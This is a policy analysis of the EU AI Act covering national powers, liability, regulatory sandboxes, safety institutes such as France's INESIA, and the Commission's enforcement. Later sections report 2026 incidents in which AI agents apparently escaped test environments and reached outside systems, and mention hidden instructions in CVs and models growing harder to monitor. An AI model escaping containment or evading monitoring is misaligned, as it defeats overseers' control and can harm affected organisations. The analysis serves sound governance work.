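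Hungary's law is the most controversial. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to ban assemblies that breach a law against showing homosexuality to minors, and to use facial recognition to identify participants. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. Attending a banned assembly is a petty offence, punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

If the identification is live, it is plainly unlawful under the Act, because a petty offence falls far below the four-year threshold. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and European digital rights groups made this objection soon after the law passed. The government's best answer is that police send still images to a forensic institute, which compares them with a register of faces afterwards. But the Act's definition of live identification includes short delays, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The objection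 seems right if the institute can return a name while the march is still under way, but the case is harder if it takes days.

Even then, the Act would forbid the practice from December 2027, when it begins to bar police from searching recordings without any link to a crime. The postponement of the high-risk rules delayed this protection by sixteen months. Until then, opponents have to rely on the right to peaceful assembly and on the EU's data protection rules for police, which allow the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary.

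The law could also deter people even if police never scan anyone, because somebody who fears identification may stay at home. In June 2025, however, a huge crowd attended Budapest Pride despite the ban. Police later announced that they would not fine the participants, which left no fine for anyone to challenge in court. The Hungarian authority responsible for the AI Act is a government minister, so the Commission is a more realistic enforcer.

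### Who pays for the harm?

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who claim that somebody's carelessness with AI harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

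Fault-based claims therefore remain a matter for national law. Suppose a bank's AI tool confuses a bakery with an insolvent company of the same name and refuses it a loan. The bakery must normally prove that the bank or the tool's provider was careless and that this caused the refusal. The evidence is in their computers, and countries differ in how readily their courts order a company to hand it over. (A mother whom a hiring tool rejects is somewhat better off, because EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof once she shows facts that suggest discrimination.)

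The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not fault. Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect in difficult cases. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool but not the bakery.

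Countries generally may not make this directive stricter, but one exception could matter for advanced AI. A producer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A country may remove this defence for specific categories of product if doing so is proportionate and justified by the public interest. The defence could decide many cases about AI models, because developers often can't predict what their models will do.

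Italy has also started to legislate on what the withdrawn directive would have covered. Its law requires the government to protect victims with burden-of-proof rules that reflect how the AI Act classifies the system. It also sends disputes about how an AI system works to the ordinary civil courts, however small the claim.

Burnat and Davidson's model gives a reason to want such rules. When penalties depend on evidence that the vendor controls, the vendor gains by limiting that evidence. Liability for the harm itself gives the vendor a reason to prevent harm even if regulators see little evidence. This argument supports strict liability more than fault-based claims, where the victim still needs evidence of carelessness. The argument depends on the vendor being able to pay, which is doubtful for a very large disaster.

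### Could a country license advanced models?

Suppose France wanted to require every developer to get a national licence before releasing an advanced model there. To get one, a developer would have to show that its model had passed tests for whether it can help build biological weapons or escape human control.

The legal case against a French licence is strong. The Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks, and only the Commission can enforce those duties. A French licence would be a second decision on the same question. The E-Commerce Directive also forbids countries to require prior authorisation specifically for online services, and a chatbot or paid access to a model is almost certainly an online service. If France could require a licence, so could the other 26 member states, and a lab might not release its models in the smaller ones.

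A French government would probably answer that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the Treaty on European Union. If its intelligence services had evidence that a model could help attackers shut down the power grid, it could argue that the licence protects the state and has little to do with the market. This argument would be more convincing for an emergency measure against one model than for a permanent licensing system. The Court of Justice would still examine whether the measure was necessary, and whether France could have asked the Commission to act instead.

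The research exclusion offers a better argument. France could regulate models that a company trains or uses internally on French territory, without regulating their release. For example, it could require the company to protect these models against theft and to test them before giving them access to its own systems. No provider has duties under the Act for a model that never reaches the market, so a national rule would not obviously duplicate the Act.

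Opponents would reply that the first recital mentions the development of AI as well as its sale, and that lawmakers excluded research to protect its freedom. They could add that the Act already imposes some duties before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, and must consider risks that arise during development. But those duties depend on the provider planning to put the model on the EU market. For a model the company intends to keep to itself, the French position seems at least arguable, and no court has decided the question.

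| National rule | Is it likely to be lawful? |
|---|---|
| Licence before the release of any advanced model | Almost certainly not |
| Compulsory national tests before release | Very probably not |
| Security and testing rules for models used only inside a company | Uncertain |
| Tests as a condition of government contracts | Yes, if proportionate and open to all EU suppliers |
| General laws that also apply to AI labs, such as those on handling dangerous pathogens | Yes |

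One reason to let countries go further than the Act is speed. The EU took more than three years to agree on the Act, while a national parliament can pass an urgent law in weeks. A single country could also try out a licensing system before it applied to the other 26. But few governments have the staff to judge whether a frontier model is safe, and a licence from an authority that couldn't run the tests properly might reassure the public without making anyone safer.

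France would probably have to notify its draft, and the Commission would very likely issue a detailed opinion. If parliament passed the law anyway, a lab could refuse to comply and ask a French court to set the law aside, and the case could then spend a year or more at the Court of Justice. Even if a rule for internal models survived the challenge, it would apply only to companies with facilities in France. That includes Mistral, but most of the leading labs train their models outside the EU, and Mistral could move its training to Belgium.

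## Do national sandboxes and real-world tests make AI safer?

Sandboxes and real-world tests might make AI safer, but hardly anyone has measured whether they do. Spain has the best-documented sandbox under the AI Act, and its main published results so far are guidelines for other companies. There seem to be no public figures on how many faults the sandbox found or how its participants' systems performed after release.

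In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment that software isn't supposed to leave. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme that can be physical, digital or a mix of both, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. So an AI system in a regulatory sandbox does not necessarily run on isolated computers.

### From application to exit report

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 so that financial technology ("fintech") companies could try out products under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to clinical trials of medicines. Some fintech sandboxes relax the rules for participants, but the AI Act's sandboxes mostly don't. Instead, they advise companies on how to comply.

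A small Portuguese company that has nearly finished a CV-ranking tool could apply to a national sandbox. Participation is voluntary, and small firms have priority. Article 58 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set common rules for selection, the test plan and the exit report. The Commission published a draft in December 2025, and the final rules may differ.

Under the draft, an authority would consider whether a project is economically viable. The European Data Protection Supervisor doubted that authorities could judge this and noted that the AI Act contains no such criterion (*Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, 2026). This seems right. Market surveillance authorities have no particular skill in picking profitable start-ups, and a project with poor commercial prospects could still teach them a lot about a risky kind of system.

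If the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a test plan, which must cover any tests on real job applicants. CVs contain personal data, so the data protection authority must take part in the supervision. Article 59 allows some public-interest projects, for example in health or energy, to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. A commercial hiring tool doesn't qualify, so this company needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR.

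During the tests, the authority helps the company identify and reduce risks. If it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, it can stop the tests permanently and must inform the AI Office.

A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. Article 57(12) extends this protection to other laws, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved and gave guidance. But the company stays liable for damage, so an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects during a test can still sue. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance for such claims.

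When a company leaves the sandbox, it gets an exit report on the tests, their results and the lessons learned. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent, but the report is not a certificate. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a stronger legal position, because the law presumes that its system complies.

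Some researchers want exit reports to carry the same presumption, which would save companies from doing the same work twice. The danger is that a company could use its participation to make a product look safer than it is, which critics of fintech sandboxes call risk-washing. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which its sandbox would give companies an assurance of compliance but leave certification to notified bodies.

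The exit report has little immediate value for the CV-ranking tool, because the provider carries out its own assessment and doesn't have to convince a notified body. The report would help mainly if an authority later investigated the tool, and even then it would be weak evidence if the provider had since replaced the underlying model.

### Tests outside a sandbox

Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. It originally covered only the uses in Annex III, such as hiring. The 2026 amendment added products such as medical devices, with effect from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main safeguards are:

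- The provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.
- The test lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
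- The provider reports serious incidents and is liable for damage.

Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

The approval rule is the weakest of these safeguards, because an authority with too few engineers for its workload could approve a risky test by default, without reviewing it. Consent is also a weaker safeguard in hiring than in most other fields, because applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse.

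For now, providers have little reason to use Article 60. Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a company can generally put a hiring tool straight on the market without asking anyone to approve a test.

### Cars, trains and aircraft

The AI Act mostly leaves AI in vehicles, trains and aircraft to the separate EU laws on those products, which are to incorporate equivalent requirements over time. Under the new Article 60a, member states may permit real-world tests of such AI before then, but don't have to. A country that wants these tests must adopt a framework for them, alone or with other countries, and notify the Commission before using it. The authorities in charge of roads or railways must then help remove practical obstacles, such as procedures for getting access to a public road.

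These frameworks must include most of the safeguards in Article 60. One rule is stricter, because the provider and the authority must agree on the test plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. But the European Parliament and Council left out two of Article 60's conditions. The frameworks don't have to require that the system's decisions be reversible, which is understandable, since a car's decision to brake can't be reversed after it leads to a collision. They also don't have to make providers register tests in the EU database. That omission is harder to justify, because registration would help authorities in one country learn from tests in another.

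Passengers in a self-driving car can consent to a test, but testers can't ask every pedestrian on a public road. Article 60a has no special rule for bystanders, so their safety will depend on the safeguards each country puts in its framework, such as speed limits or a trained driver who can take over.

### Who runs the sandbox for which system?

The amendment also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, but only for the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot that a lab builds on its own model. The Portuguese company would go to a national sandbox if it licensed its model from somebody else.

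This division prevents a lab from choosing the most lenient national sandbox for its chatbot. But the AI Office doesn't have to open a sandbox, and the law sets no date for one. The Commission originally proposed one from 2028, according to CMS.

Small and medium-sized companies get priority in the AI Office's sandbox too. This is a little odd, because few of them build both a general-purpose model and a product on top of it. The smaller companies that benefit may mostly be suppliers whose AI is built into a large online platform.

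### What countries have built

Spain created the legal basis for its pilot through Royal Decree 817/2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. It received 44 applications by January 2025, chose 12 and started the tests in April 2025. Its data protection and medicines agencies take part.

All 12 systems are high-risk. They include a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system, software that checks job applications against a job's requirements, and a system that transcribes emergency calls. Others give early warning of incidents in crowds or protect data flows in the electricity network. This variety helps a regulator learn about many sectors but makes the results harder to compare.

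In December 2025, AESIA used experience from the sandbox to publish guidelines on complying with the Act (Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). Spain also planned a report on best practice. Spain's rules promise participants permanent confidentiality for their business secrets and the data they supply. This probably helped attract applicants, but it will make it harder for outsiders to check what the sandbox achieved.

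Lithuania was also early, announcing its plans in October 2024. Under its law, any company can get training, advice and a risk analysis, and selected companies also get legal help with real-world tests. A Lithuanian member of parliament described the scheme on 15 April 2026, at a meeting the European Parliament held for national parliamentarians to compare progress. The record of the meeting by Keuten (2026), in *Échange interparlementaire*, includes neither results from Lithuania's pilots nor the number of participants.

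Most speakers from the other countries had less to report. An Italian member acknowledged that Italy was behind Lithuania. A Portuguese member warned that the telecoms regulator Portugal had chosen to supervise AI did not yet have the necessary expertise. Keuten, representing the Belgian parliament, complained that "sandbox" was mainly a buzzword and that Belgian politicians were promising to study the idea without producing anything tangible.

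Latvia has passed a law that lets companies in a sandbox temporarily depart from certain legal obligations. This can apply only to Latvian rules, because a national parliament can't suspend an EU regulation.

Ahern used public information from governments and lawyers to assess how far each country had got with its sandbox by June 2025. Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were actively preparing one, four had said they intended to set one up, and 16 had published no detailed plans. The count omits Greece. Some of the 16 may have been working on a sandbox without publicising it, and the figures are now well out of date.

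Ahern suggests that experience with fintech sandboxes helped some countries move faster. The evidence for this is weak. In Ahern's list, eight of the ten countries with plans had run a fintech sandbox, but so had ten of the 16 without plans.

### Will companies want to take part?

Ahern's study combines this count with a legal analysis of the Act and earlier research on fintech, and identifies three problems. Sandboxes take up a lot of authorities' staff time, and authorities need staff who understand technology, product safety and fundamental rights. National sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, which would encourage companies to choose the easiest one. Companies may also not find a sandbox attractive enough to apply.

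The last problem matters most for safety, because a sandbox can't find faults in systems that never enter it. A company has to show its trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors. It also risks revealing that its product is far from ready, and the authority could then stop the tests. In return, it gets advice and protection from fines, but no certificate and generally no exemption from the law. Ahern expects some larger companies to rely on their own lawyers and testers instead.

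Spain's 44 applications for 12 places suggest demand for sandboxes, at least for a well-publicized first pilot. The count doesn't show whether the companies with the riskiest products applied.

EU governments are trying to make regulatory sandboxes more consistent. On 4 December 2026 they agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for the principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The principles let sandboxes grant temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, but they are only a recommendation, so they can't add exemptions to the AI Act.

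### What can regulators learn?

A sandbox could make AI safer even if it improved none of the systems in it, because the officials who run it might become better at inspecting other systems later. An inspector who has spent six months testing one CV-ranking tool for discrimination will probably know what to ask the provider of the next one.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues use a sociological model to explain how such learning might spread among individual companies, the bodies that supervise or advise them, and the Commission, which can propose changes to the rules. When a company assesses its own product, most of what it learns stays inside the company. In a sandbox, the authority helps settle what a requirement such as "sufficient robustness" means for a particular system, and other authorities can learn the answer from the exit report.

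This is plausible but untested. The paper also describes the risk that companies, which usually know far more about their technology than officials do, will persuade an authority to accept whatever is cheap to implement. An authority that learned about hiring tools mainly from the companies selling them could become a worse regulator.

To make results reusable, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues recommend software that records the requirements and tests in machine-readable form, shows each participant the relevant information, and logs the results. One of their two examples is the Sandbox Configurator, which two of the paper's authors helped design. A shared format would let a Finnish authority rerun a Spanish test instead of just reading about it.

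How much sandboxes improve safety depends heavily on who can see the exit reports. Under Article 57, the Commission and the AI Board get access only if the company agrees, and both the company and the authority must agree to publication. The EDPS found the draft rules unclear about whether an authority could publish the main findings when a company objects. If it can't, companies will probably release the reports that make them look good, and regulators elsewhere will learn least from the failures.

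The EDPS also recommended sandboxes for particular technologies, such as large language models, alongside those for particular sectors. A hospital and a bank may both have a chatbot that invents facts. If regulators examine the two chatbots in separate health and finance sandboxes, they may notice the invented facts in each case but miss the common cause.

### Telling safety from business support

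The AI Act puts sandboxes in a chapter called "Measures in support of innovation", and its aims for them include competitiveness and faster market access. Research on fintech sandboxes has mostly measured these outcomes. Ahern cites studies that link sandboxes to more venture investment, while a World Bank review found mixed evidence on whether they increased competition. These findings don't show whether the products became safer.

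Business support can also improve safety. A start-up that gets free advice on testing for bias may well sell a less biased product. But sandbox companies could also have good results because careful companies are more likely to apply and authorities are more likely to accept them. A company that knows its product is dangerous has a strong reason not to apply.

Several kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

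| What to measure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Faults found by the same independent test at entry and exit | Whether systems improve during the sandbox |
| Results of that test on similar systems outside the sandbox | Whether they would have improved anyway |
| Projects stopped or abandoned, with the reasons | Whether authorities keep dangerous systems off the market |
| Serious incidents after release | Whether any improvement lasts |
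| Sandbox tests that inspectors later use on other products | Whether regulators have learned something useful |
| Time to market and investment raised | Whether the sandbox helps business |

The comparison with systems outside the sandbox is the most important and the hardest to get right. When there are more suitable applicants than places, an authority could draw lots among them and test the systems of both the admitted and the rejected companies a year later. The rejected companies would have been just as willing to take part, so a difference between the groups would be much better evidence that the sandbox had an effect. The whole exercise would cost little more than the tests, although the rejected companies would need a reason to cooperate, such as a free copy of their results.

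A single country's sandbox is too small to judge by serious incidents alone. If one system in 20 caused a serious incident each year, Spain could expect fewer than one a year among its 12 participants, even if the sandbox had no effect. Countries would have to combine their data or count the faults found in standard tests, since faults are much more common than serious incidents.

### Agents and advanced models

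No public record shows that an AI Act sandbox has tested an autonomous agent. The nearest case in Spain is probably an AI telephone system that monitors patients. This system and the one for emergency calls may use language models. The published descriptions of the 12 projects don't specify the models used, so it is unclear whether any participant built its product on one of the most advanced models.

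Deckenbrunnen and colleagues consider sandboxes especially valuable for technologies that existing rules only partly cover, such as agents. In a sandbox, an authority could learn a good deal about an agent that handles job applications from start to finish. Officials could watch how it behaves when an applicant hides instructions in a CV, or when it has access to the company's email.

Testing the same agent under Article 60 would be harder because its decisions must be reversible. A recruiter can ignore a ranking but can't take back 400 rejection letters that the agent has already sent. The provider would probably have to make the agent wait for a person's approval before each important step. That would make the test safer, but the provider would learn little about how the agent behaves when nobody is checking.

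National sandboxes and the planned EU sandbox are for AI systems, not for general-purpose models on their own. An authority might discover that a hiring agent leaks personal data, but it would be unlikely to find out whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, because the test plan would not cover that.

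## What can a national government do about the most advanced AI models?

A national government can find out what an advanced model is capable of, warn the organisations at risk and press the European Commission to act. All of this depends on having people who can test such models, and most governments have very few. A government can't order an AI lab to change a model, because only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

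Suppose the Dutch cybersecurity agency discovers that a newly released American model can break into hospital networks with little human help. The Netherlands would have these options:

| Means | What the Netherlands could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies | Test the model, warn hospitals and help them fix weaknesses | They can't change the model |
| Request to the AI Office | Ask it to look into the lab's chatbot | The Office has four months to reply and may decline |
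| Seat on the AI Board | Raise the case with the Commission and other governments | The Board only advises |
| Vote in the Council | Support stricter rules | Needs a Commission proposal and a large majority |
| AI safety institute | Measure the danger in a way others can check | Labs can refuse early access |
| Public funding and compute | Pay for better defences and safety research | Takes years to have an effect |
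| Diplomacy | Seek promises from labs and other governments | The promises are rarely binding |

Only the security agencies could do much in the first week. The other means matter more for the next model than for this one.

### Influence in Brussels

Every member state's government can comment on the evaluation of a model through the AI Board, but can't start or stop one. Article 92 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to consult the Board before it evaluates a model. The Board also meets too rarely to handle an emergency. Uuk reports that after the Board's November 2026 meeting, the next one was due in early March. The Irish presidency of the Council chaired the November meeting, but under new rules the members will elect a chair for two years. An elected chair will have more time to follow up a difficult case, because presidencies change every six months.

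A government with good evidence might do better to approach the scientific panel, which can send the Commission a formal warning about a model. Governments can't tell the panel what to conclude, which makes its warnings more credible. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel's experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which labs lost control of models. They also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and whether people can still monitor advanced models.

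A national government's strongest formal power is its vote in the Council, which can rewrite the Act together with the European Parliament. But a law needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, and the Council can generally vote only on what the Commission has proposed. The Commission can adjust some details itself, such as the computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Governments can block such a change, but only with the same majority.

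Governments have also used their influence to argue for weaker rules, so giving them more influence over advanced models would not necessarily make those models safer. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the models behind chatbots. The French government worried that strict rules would hold back Mistral, then less than a year old. The final Act contains binding duties for such models, but the heaviest apply only to those with systemic risk.

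### Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies

In the hospital case, the Dutch agency could warn hospitals the same day and tell them which weaknesses to fix first, without needing permission from Brussels. Speed is important because advanced AI can produce the code for a cyberattack in minutes or hours, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, compared the low cost of such attacks with prices on the grey market, where a single major vulnerability can sell for over €1 million.

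An agency can test a released model through the same interface as any customer, but only with the model's safeguards on. To test it without them, or before release, the agency needs the lab's cooperation. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, such access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A lab that offers access voluntarily can withdraw it or limit it to some countries. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access.

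Intelligence services may know more than anyone about how foreign states use these models, but their findings are hard to use in a case against a lab. The lab has a right to see the evidence against it, and a service will rarely agree to reveal its sources. Any test the service ran would have to be repeated in a form that the government can disclose, which a civilian institute is better suited to do.

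### France's INESIA

France has had a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, since early 2025. It studies how advanced AI behaves, develops methods for testing it, helps to apply regulation and works to limit large-scale risks, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. Its researchers and engineers come from four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
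- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

Two government offices steer INESIA. The SGDSN is the defence and security secretariat under the prime minister, and the DGE is a directorate of the economy ministry that promotes French business. This arrangement may help INESIA get attention from both security officials and industry. But it also gives an office with an interest in the success of French AI companies a say over the body that tests models, which could become awkward if INESIA found a serious problem in a Mistral model.

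The government set up INESIA without creating a new legal entity, which probably explains why INESIA has no separate published budget. Figures for related bodies give only a rough idea of its funding. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, put the SGDSN's funding for 2026 at €318 million, an increase of €23 million, but that money also pays for ANSSI and the state's secure communications. Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). For comparison, the British government gave the team that became its AI safety institute an initial £100 million.

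INESIA presented its work at a public event on 7 December 2026, almost two years after it was founded. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the publications released that day as INESIA's first, and as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety even though the country is far behind the United States and China in building models.

The work covers four fields. In cybersecurity, the researchers measured how much a model can contribute to an attack on an information system. In biology and chemistry, they measured how much sensitive knowledge models reveal. They also examined how models respond to competing narratives in public debate, which helps the government detect foreign manipulation. The fourth field is AI agents, but ANSSI's summary of it repeats the description of the cybersecurity work, apparently by mistake.

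ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the cybersecurity work. It should help French officials judge whether a lab's safety claims are plausible, and ANSSI will use such results when it advises on deploying agents securely. But three of the four fields, all except AI agents, are largely about people misusing models. None of the fields is specifically about loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes, although work on agents may cover part of it.

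For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen evaluation methods, build more French expertise in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and work on diagnosing incidents. It also wants closer technical cooperation with institutes abroad. ANSSI does not mention any agreement with a lab for access to unreleased models. Such an agreement would probably improve INESIA's work more than any of these plans.

### Which other member states have an institute?

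As of December 2026, France appears to be the only member state with an operating AI safety institute, though there is no official register of such bodies and a recent announcement elsewhere could easily have been missed. When governments founded an international network of institutes in November 2024, France was the only member state to join in its own name, and the Commission joined for the EU as a whole.

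Several countries have bodies that could become the core of an institute. Germany's federal cybersecurity office and Italy's ACN do work similar to ANSSI's, and Spain's AESIA already has AI specialists. But AESIA is a regulator, and its engineers will soon have thousands of ordinary AI systems to oversee. An institute set up inside such an agency would need staff reserved for work on advanced models, because otherwise AI hiring tools and chatbots would take up all their time.

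Smaller countries might do better to share an institute. Norway, which is outside the EU, will make the safety of the most advanced models its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six EU member states take part in that cooperation: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden. None of them has announced a joint institute, but together they have universities, supercomputers and security agencies that none could match alone.

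### Why build an institute without powers?

Britain opened its AI safety institute in 2023 without any power to regulate. In late 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let the institute and its American counterpart test models before release. A lab may speak more openly to scientists who can't fine it, and it gets free expert testing in return. But a lab can also refuse, and is most likely to do so when it expects bad results.

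The AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model but may have to use what it finds against the lab. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a national institute's staff would be natural candidates. An institute can also develop a test that the Office later uses in an investigation. ANSSI presents INESIA's work partly as support for applying the AI Act at EU level.

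Both INESIA and the AI Office can compare methods with other countries through the international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Small choices in how a test is run can greatly change its result. An agent that fails a hacking test after ten attempts may pass after a hundred, or with better tools. If French and British evaluators report different results for the same model, they can use the network to find out whether they tested it differently. The network has no authority over labs or its own members.

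An institute also makes the government's other tools more useful. For example, a minister who can explain exactly what a model did in a test will have more influence on the AI Board than one who has only read press reports about it.

The main argument against national institutes is the shortage of evaluators. If ten countries each hired five, the AI Office might lose the candidates it needs to use its much stronger powers. An institute could also reassure the public without making anything safer, particularly if it publishes only harmless results. These are good reasons to have a few capable institutes instead of 27 small ones, but weaker reasons to have only the AI Office, because it cannot see classified information as easily as a national body can and because an outside check on the Commission's judgement is useful.

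### Public funding and compute

Governments can pay for safety research that labs have little reason to fund, such as independent tests or better defences for hospitals. They can also provide computing power. A government that co-finances a large public supercomputer, as Germany does with JUPITER, could reserve time on it for safety research. That would be enough to study open-weight models in depth, but such a machine has a small fraction of the chips a leading lab uses.

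A government has some influence over companies that want its money. France's public investment bank, for example, owns part of Mistral. The French government could ask for safety commitments when it invests more, though it would also have a financial interest in the company. American labs that depend on private investors have little reason to accept conditions from a European government, except perhaps in return for a large contract or a site for a data centre.

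### How the Commission responded to the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and gained access to outside systems. These incidents were the first serious test of the Act's rules on advanced models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its incident; Anthropic also discloses one during the summer |
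| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| By 9 September | Virkkunen confirms the first information requests to selected labs |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests |
| November | The Commission asks both labs for more details |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

The Commission was slow to learn about the first incident. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had heard about it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A code of practice that both labs had signed calls for them to file a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the Act's reporting duty may not apply to incidents during tests before release, for reasons that lawyers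 still dispute.

The first information requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not write to every lab, because it was already in close contact with some. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Office also wanted to know how labs secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor what people do with the models.

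In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but the labs had known about the incidents for months by then.

Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the labs' replies. If it opens a case, it can demand access to models, require a lab to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a lab with tens of billions in revenue, an order to change how it tests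 models could cost more than the fine.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over either incident, because both happened during tests and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release from the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

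The lawyers' argument fits the wording well if a lab had not yet released the model anywhere in the EU. It also makes sense as policy, because labs test models to find dangerous behaviour, and a lab that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong might run fewer tests or record less about them.

The Commission has several possible answers, and they are not equally good.

**The model may already have been on the market.** The exclusion covers only activities before release. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, it had a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the exclusion would not obviously cover further tests. This is the Commission's strongest argument, but it depends on which version the lab was testing.

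**The lab released the model later.** Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to consider risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. When such a model reaches the EU market, the Commission can check whether the provider seriously considered an earlier escape in its risk assessment. The Act clearly covers that assessment, so the Commission would not have to punish the lab for the test itself. Bloomberg's sources may have had something like this in mind.

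**The agents acted in the real world.** The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. A court would probably still find this argument weak, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an agent that leaves its test environment by accident is hardly part of a planned trial.

Timing is another difficulty. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, but the Commission's power to fine model providers began only on 2 August. The labs' duties already applied in July, but a fine for conduct that month would raise the same problem of retroactive punishment as a late national law on penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a lab's security or risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,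 2026) points out that the Commission can also punish a lab for refusing to answer an information request. Neither lab seems to have refused.

The Act probably doesn't cover an isolated test of a model that never reaches the EU market, though it probably covers how a lab handles the same danger in a model it sells there. If the EU courts interpret the exclusion broadly, governments that want rules for internal testing will have to amend the Act or try national laws, which would reach few of the leading labs.

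### What did national authorities do?

No national authority in the EU appears to have publicly announced an investigation or order in response to the incidents. Public information doesn't make clear which countries they affected, and in November the Commission was still asking the labs where the EU was affected. The Future Society and other groups say in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

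National authorities may have helped victims without announcing it, as cybersecurity agencies often do. They also have several laws to work with, none of which was written for an AI agent that escapes from a test:

- **Cybersecurity law.** Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, many important organisations must warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. This can tell the authority that an attack happened, but the duty falls on the victim, and the authority's powers are mostly about the victim's security.
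- **Data protection law.** If an agent obtained personal data, the organisation that held the data normally had 72 hours to tell its data protection authority. That authority could also investigate the lab if the GDPR applied to what the lab did.
- **Criminal law.** EU rules require countries to punish people who intentionally break into computer systems. A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent if the engineers had tried to keep the agent inside its test environment.

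A victim could also sue the lab under national law, but would have to prove carelessness, which is usually hard because the lab holds the records.

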